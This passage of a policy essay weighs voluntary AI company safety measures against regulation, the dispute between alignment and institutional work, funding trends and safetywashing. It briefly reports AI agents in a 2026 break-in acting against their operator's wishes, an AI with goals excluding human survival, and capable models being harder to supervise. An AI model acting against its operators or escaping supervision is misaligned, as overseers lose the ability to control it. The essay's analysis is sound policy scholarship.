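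In a hypothetical case, a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign for it would be certain to succeed but cost $30 million, for a net benefit of $70 million. If the companies voluntarily do something worth slightly more than $70 million, the public does better by not campaigning. The companies avoid the expense of providing the last $30 million or so of protection and save their own lobbying costs, so nobody is worse off than under the law.

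In general, if the law is worth B to the public and the campaign costs K, the companies have to offer about B − K. When people are hard to organise, K is large and the companies need to offer very little. If the campaign in the example cost $95 million, the companies would need to provide only $5 million of protection. If it cost more than $100 million, they would have no reason to offer anything.

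So companies should do more when the threat of regulation is greater. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more when membership of conservation groups was higher.

Forestalling a law can thus be efficient. The inequality from the first section slightly understates the case for voluntary measures because it omits the cost of passing and enforcing a law. Subtracting that cost from g, the reduction in risk that the law would bring, makes displacement easier to justify.

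But this good result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary measure is worth. If people think a measure worth $20 million is worth $70 million, they will call off a campaign that would have left them $50 million better off. Discouragingly, Malhotra and colleagues found that voters hardly distinguished between a modest programme and an ambitious one. A frontier safety framework is even harder to judge than a promise about recycled plastic.

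The measure also has to last. Once a campaign has broken up, its members can't easily regroup if a company drops its promise, and a company that knows this has less reason to keep its word. Anthropic has revised its own policy many times. A law can change too, but the company that has to obey it usually doesn't make that decision.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time, boycotts and a regulator to this analysis. In their model, activists can boycott a company until it improves. Without an active regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and having this option helps the activists and harms the company. When the regulator is active, the option helps the company and harms the activists. The company then restrains itself to forestall regulation, and activists boycott it partly to make regulation more likely.

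Egorov and Harstad find that allowing companies to regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delays. They treat the conflict as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping another will give way. A regulator that expects a company to fix the problem has a reason to wait, and so does a company that expects the regulator to leave it alone. The problem goes unfixed while both wait. As in the first section's example of a delayed law, the harm from even a short delay can outweigh the benefit of the voluntary measure.

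### From support for a law to the chance of passing it

If the carbon tax result applied directly to the first section's inequality, m < d × g, then d, the fall in the chance of a law, would be 0.15. With a law that would cut risk by 40 points, as before, the measure would have to cut risk by more than 6 points to be worth having. The confidence interval of 2 to 29 points would put the break-even figure between about 1 and 12 points.

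But a 15-point fall in support may lower the chance of a law by more or less than 15 points. Suppose voters decide the matter in a referendum, and polling errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Support before and after the mild measure | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Risk the measure must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
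| 70% to 55% | Nearly 100% | 84% | 6 points |
| 55% to 40% | 84% | 2% | 33 points |
| 35% to 20% | 0.1% | Nearly 0% | Less than 0.1 points |

A fall in support can defeat a law that had a narrow majority, but the same fall makes almost no difference to a law that was going to lose anyway. Etzioni assumes the second case when he defends treating symptoms.

Malhotra's simulations show a similar jump. He reports that supporters of regulation had the upper hand in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if all companies joined a modest programme, and 4% if all joined an ambitious one. If having the upper hand meant passing a law, the modest programme would have lowered the law's chance of passing by 52 percentage points. It would have to cut risk by about 21 points to make up for that. These were simulated political contests, however, and there is no comparable record from any legislature.

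Most laws don't depend on a referendum. Britain still has no AI regulator, although most people there want one, and SB 1047 failed in California because the governor vetoed it. Where public opinion has so little influence, a fall in public support might not matter much. The opinions of a few ministers, legislators and donors matter far more, and surveys of the public don't measure their influence.

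Survey participants also hear about a mild measure from a neutral source, with nobody criticising it. In a real debate, campaigners would point out its faults, much as the researchers did in Study 4, and its effect on support for the stronger one would probably shrink. On the other hand, a company can advertise its voluntary measures for years, while a survey mentions them once.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI safety measures, though it would not be difficult to run one. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups and ask them all whether the government should have the power to block the release of a dangerous AI model. Before asking, they would tell the second group that a public institute already tests such models, and the third group that the institute tests them but can't stop a release. If support were lower in the second group than in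 the other two, institutes could limit the loss of support by stating plainly in every report that they have no power to act on what they find.

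## The dispute over technical and institutional work in AI safety

AI safety researchers disagree about whether their field has put too much effort into engineering and too little into laws and public bodies. The concern is that researchers, like voters, may settle for a mild remedy when they could push for a stronger one.

### Casper's case for institutions

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper comparing AI policy with tobacco, argued against the field's priorities in a March 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He mainly criticizes research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to serve its operators' goals and intentions.

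In Casper's view, alignment is enough for safety only if two conditions hold. First, wider social effects must not cause a catastrophe, which they could do even if every system did what its operator wanted. Second, the people who control AI must be reliably benevolent and responsible.

Casper thinks the second condition is likely to fail because powerful AI will probably spread. He doubts that a small coalition could keep it to itself, and points out that no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Once many developers have the technology, some will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and a well-aligned system would serve them too. Progress on alignment could even make things worse by speeding up AI development and making misuse more harmful.

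Casper's best example is nuclear technology. Power stations reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, as their users intend. Engineers have nearly solved the "alignment" problem for nuclear weapons, yet the weapons still endanger the world for institutional reasons. Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their day.

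Casper offers two explanations for the field's focus on alignment. Most people in the field are trained to solve well-defined technical problems. The focus also suits AI companies, because if the danger lies in the AI and not in the companies, the answer is to let them build it properly, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. He wants the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

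A motive to favour a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false, and Casper's essay doesn't show that any particular law failed because of alignment research. Its argument about the two conditions is much stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### The reply from biology laboratories

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that he knew of hardly anyone in his field who thought alignment was sufficient. He said that alignment researchers talked about governance and competitive races all the time, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, had given up technical research for governance. Another commenter said he did technical work because he was better at it, but gave almost all his donations to governance.

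Casper replied that he was interested in people's actions rather than their statements, and that most researchers on topics such as interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, acted as if alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, because it picked out people who do technical work and then cited that work as proof of what they believed. Byrnes seems right, since people who do only technical work may still think that institutional work is needed.

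Byrnes also argued that nobody can follow good safety practices until somebody has invented them. His example was BSL-4, the highest level of biological containment. He complained that a laboratory in Wuhan was studying potential pandemic viruses at the much lower BSL-2, but he did not think this made inventing BSL-4 a waste of time. He thought some people should make the equipment cheap and easy to use, while others campaign for laboratories to use it or to stop the most dangerous research altogether.

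A simple calculation shows why technical and institutional work can help each other. Suppose AI developers together pose 100 points of risk, spread evenly among them. A safety method removes some fraction of the risk from each developer that uses it. The table gives the total reduction.

| | 20% of developers use the method | 80% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Method removes 10% of a user's risk | 2 points | 8 points |
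| Method removes 80% of a user's risk | 16 points | 64 points |

In the 2-point case, a law that raises use to 80% adds 6 points, and better engineering adds 14. Doing both adds 62, far more than the sum of the separate gains. The table leaves out Casper's worry that better alignment speeds up development, which would add some risk back.

Casper agreed that BSL-4 laboratories were good and said he did not oppose alignment solutions. He was telling frontier companies and their allies that they gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. But he thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough. In terms of the table, he thought developers were probably already in the lower row and mainly needed to move to the right. Byrnes expected future AI to be much harder to align than today's, so he thought the methods were still inadequate.

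The break-ins of 2026 count against Casper on this point. By his own definition, the attack on Hugging Face was an alignment failure, because OpenAI's agents did something their operator did not want. But OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, so better institutions might also have prevented the attack.

The episode also shows a limit of the nuclear comparison, since a bomb can't decide to launch itself. One commenter objected that Casper had left out the danger the field was founded to address, an AI with goals of its own that don't include human survival.

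### Whether capable AI would change the institutions

Another commenter rejected the word "neverending". He argued that if people build AI much more capable than themselves and manage to control or align it, they will not face the same institutional problems as today. He thought people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter. He expected the crucial period to last a few decades at most, after which present-day humans would have little influence over what happened.

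Casper thought this view assumed that a small regime would take over from normal human institutions. He considered that unlikely, and warned that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied assuming this. He said that institutions had already changed to suit the internet and widespread democracy, and that he cared about whether they made good decisions, not whether the existing ones survived. Casper apologised for implying that the commenter wanted people to lose control, but they did not settle the main question.

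David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors on the tobacco paper, uses a thought experiment that supports the opposite view. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he asks what would happen if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. He suspects that many people would immediately start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If the head of one AI company were the only person to wake up smarter, power would become extremely concentrated.

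The history of nuclear test bans partly supports Krueger. Governments agreed on a comprehensive ban decades after seismologists learned to monitor one. They needed the will to agree more than extra intelligence. Very capable AI might still help by finding compromises or checking compliance, so the commenter could turn out to be right. Even then, today's institutions would have to last through the decades he describes, while people decide who builds such systems and on what terms.

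Krueger adds an economic reason why the problem isn't purely technical. Safety costs money, and a company that reduces the risk of human extinction gets only a tiny part of the benefit. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average, which the company's accounts would leave out. If companies took a million such gambles, the chance of extinction would be about 63%.

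He also describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the temptation to deploy it grows. Even if no one mentions a law, partial technical progress can therefore act as a licence to deploy, which is the third route to displacement.

### Technical AI governance

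Some technical work is meant to help governance directly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines its subject as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, and excludes work that only makes AI systems safer or more reliable. Casper is one of the paper's many co-authors, so his objection is not to technical work as such.

Technical work can support governance in three ways, according to Reuel and colleagues.

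- It can identify where rules are needed. For example, researchers who track progress in AI-generated video can warn of convincing fakes before they spread.
- It can inform a choice between rules. A better model of how some harm comes about could help officials design a policy aimed at its cause.
- It can make a rule easier to enforce or obey. If auditors could test a model reliably without seeing its inner workings, more outsiders could check whether a developer had met its safety requirements.

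Watermarking shows why such research matters. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images that a detector can recognise, and a law requiring one would accomplish little if anyone could remove it. Several governments have taken up watermarking, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing methods can achieve what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves.

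Reuel and colleagues write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not mean AI governance had been "solved". Some questions are mainly political, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions. Some tools can also be misused. For example, hardware that lets a regulator monitor a huge training run might let a government spy on ordinary users. They warn against relying only on technical fixes, partly because this can leave out democratic oversight.

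This definition of technical AI governance depends on a tool's purpose, which can change after somebody builds it. Researchers may design an evaluation for a regulator, and a company may later cite it to argue that no regulator is needed. The term therefore describes a research programme well, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will complement governance.

### Safety as a sociotechnical problem

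Reuel and colleagues treat technical work as a way to carry out governance. They contrast this with sociotechnical approaches, which treat society and technology as one system. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson took a sociotechnical position in their 2023 *Science* editorial "AI safety on whose terms?", arguing that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or which values AI should serve.

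On this view, even the question "Is this model safe?" may be badly posed. Casper cites an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model. A model that writes a polite email asking someone to update their bank details may be helping a bank or a thief. The text can be identical in both cases, so testing it won't show which. To prevent the theft, someone has to know who is sending the email and be able to stop them.

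The earlier cases fit the sociotechnical view well. A risk score affects people through the clerk who accepts it, and a monitor protects people only if someone understands its alerts and has the authority to act on them. The view also explains how a problem can be reduced to what a tool measures, since choosing what to measure is already a political choice.

The view that engineering and institutions are inseparable is less helpful for budgeting, because a funder who accepts it must still decide whether to hire an engineer or a lawyer. Krueger's practical advice is more specific. He wants much more technical work that supports governance, and he thinks safety researchers should learn from AI ethics researchers, whose field he says the safety community barely understands.

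### Where the people and money have gone

If technical work draws effort away from governance, some of that shift should show up in jobs and grants. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked full-time in each part of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset covering 2005 to June 2026, adds up individual grants and counts research papers.

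| Measure | Technical safety | Governance and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 2022 | About 300 | About 100 |
| Full-time staff, 2025 | About 600 | About 500 |
| Itemised grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million |
| Research activity | Papers on interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025 | Scholars listing AI governance as an interest rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025 |

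Non-technical staff probably grew less than the staff figures suggest. Taken at face value, the figures contradict the claim of displacement, because non-technical staff grew fivefold, from 100 to 500, while technical staff only doubled. But McAleese's own trend for non-technical staff is about 30% a year, and working back from 500 at that rate gives roughly 230 people in 2022. Working back from 600 at his 21% trend for technical staff gives about 340. The non-technical share would then have risen only from about 40% to 45%.

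McAleese reached these numbers by looking at organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and research, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers thought his figures of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low. If he missed many technical staff at the companies, technical staff make up a larger share of the field than his totals suggest.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, about 46-fold. However, the yearly figures it quotes omit 2019, when the funder Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That grant was about three times the 2023 total, so governance funding did not rise steadily from almost nothing.

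Technical funding has grown a great deal since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A wider category that also includes security and "fieldbuilding", such as training programmes, grew from $168 million to $351 million, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 the funder expected that category to exceed $1 billion for the year, and it had approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation.

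Coefficient Giving also funds governance, and recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but neither document gives a separate total for governance. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. At the top of that range, a two-year grant would total $4 million, a fortieth of the alignment grant. This compares an exceptional grant with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how the funder divides its money overall, but it does show how much the funder is now willing to give to technical work.

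Other funders are growing too. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money may be counted twice. The bulletin doesn't separate technical work from governance, and funders' priorities differ. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give $250 million, and its AI programme covers biological and cyber defence, model safety and effects on young people. These subjects fit Casper's complaint about technical framing. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritises efforts to restrict AI, including liability laws, speed limits and off-switches.

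With so much new money, governance could receive more than before even as its share of the total falls. Suppose total funding rises from $100 million to $300 million while the share for governance falls from 40% to 20%. Governance then receives $60 million instead of $40 million. Technical work has displaced governance funding only if some of the remaining $240 million would otherwise have gone to governance, and donors who want to fund engineers might have given less instead.

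Technical and institutional work do compete to some extent. Coefficient Giving admits that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", and it describes its own staff's time as the main limit on its work. Even with enough money to fund both, time spent assessing an alignment laboratory can't be used to assess a policy institute. Coefficient Giving also competes for staff with AI companies, where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. Governments and charities that want people who understand frontier models face the same problem.

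Governance work has grown alongside technical work, at least until 2025, but it is unclear from the public figures whether it would have grown faster without the growth in technical work. The large increase in technical funding in 2026 makes this question more pressing. Funders could make it much easier to answer by publishing separate totals for technical and governance work.

### When safety research measures capability

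Comparing budgets in this way assumes that spending on technical safety makes AI safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues challenged that assumption by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. More capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore train a more capable model, as it planned to do anyway, and present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

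If the correlation between a safety score and general ability is 0.9, for example, ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the score (0.9²). The benchmark may still measure something that matters, since a model that knows more medicine will probably give safer medical advice. But it is a poor measure of whether safety research made a difference.

Casper cites the paper as evidence that much of the field's past work may not have improved safety on balance. He also mentions research that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which became a standard way to make chatbots useful. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method becoming ordinary practice in machine learning. Much of that work would be hard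 to classify as either safety or product development.

The models that Ren and colleagues studied are long out of date, and results from 2026 are mixed on whether more capable models are safer. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused far more forbidden requests for help with hacking, but OpenAI had also improved its safeguards, so capability alone may not explain the difference. OpenAI also found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Scores on refusal tests could therefore improve while the company became less able to notice what a model did unasked.

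Safetywashing can displace governance if officials take such scores as proof that engineers have the problem under control. Casper, who posts on the forum as scasper, made a related point about Anthropic's May 2024 interpretability research. He accepted that the researchers had been open about how much work remained. But he thought claims about finding "interpretable features" in large models contributed to a misconception among the public and in government that the problem was solved or soon would be. He didn't name any official who had dropped a proposal for that reason.
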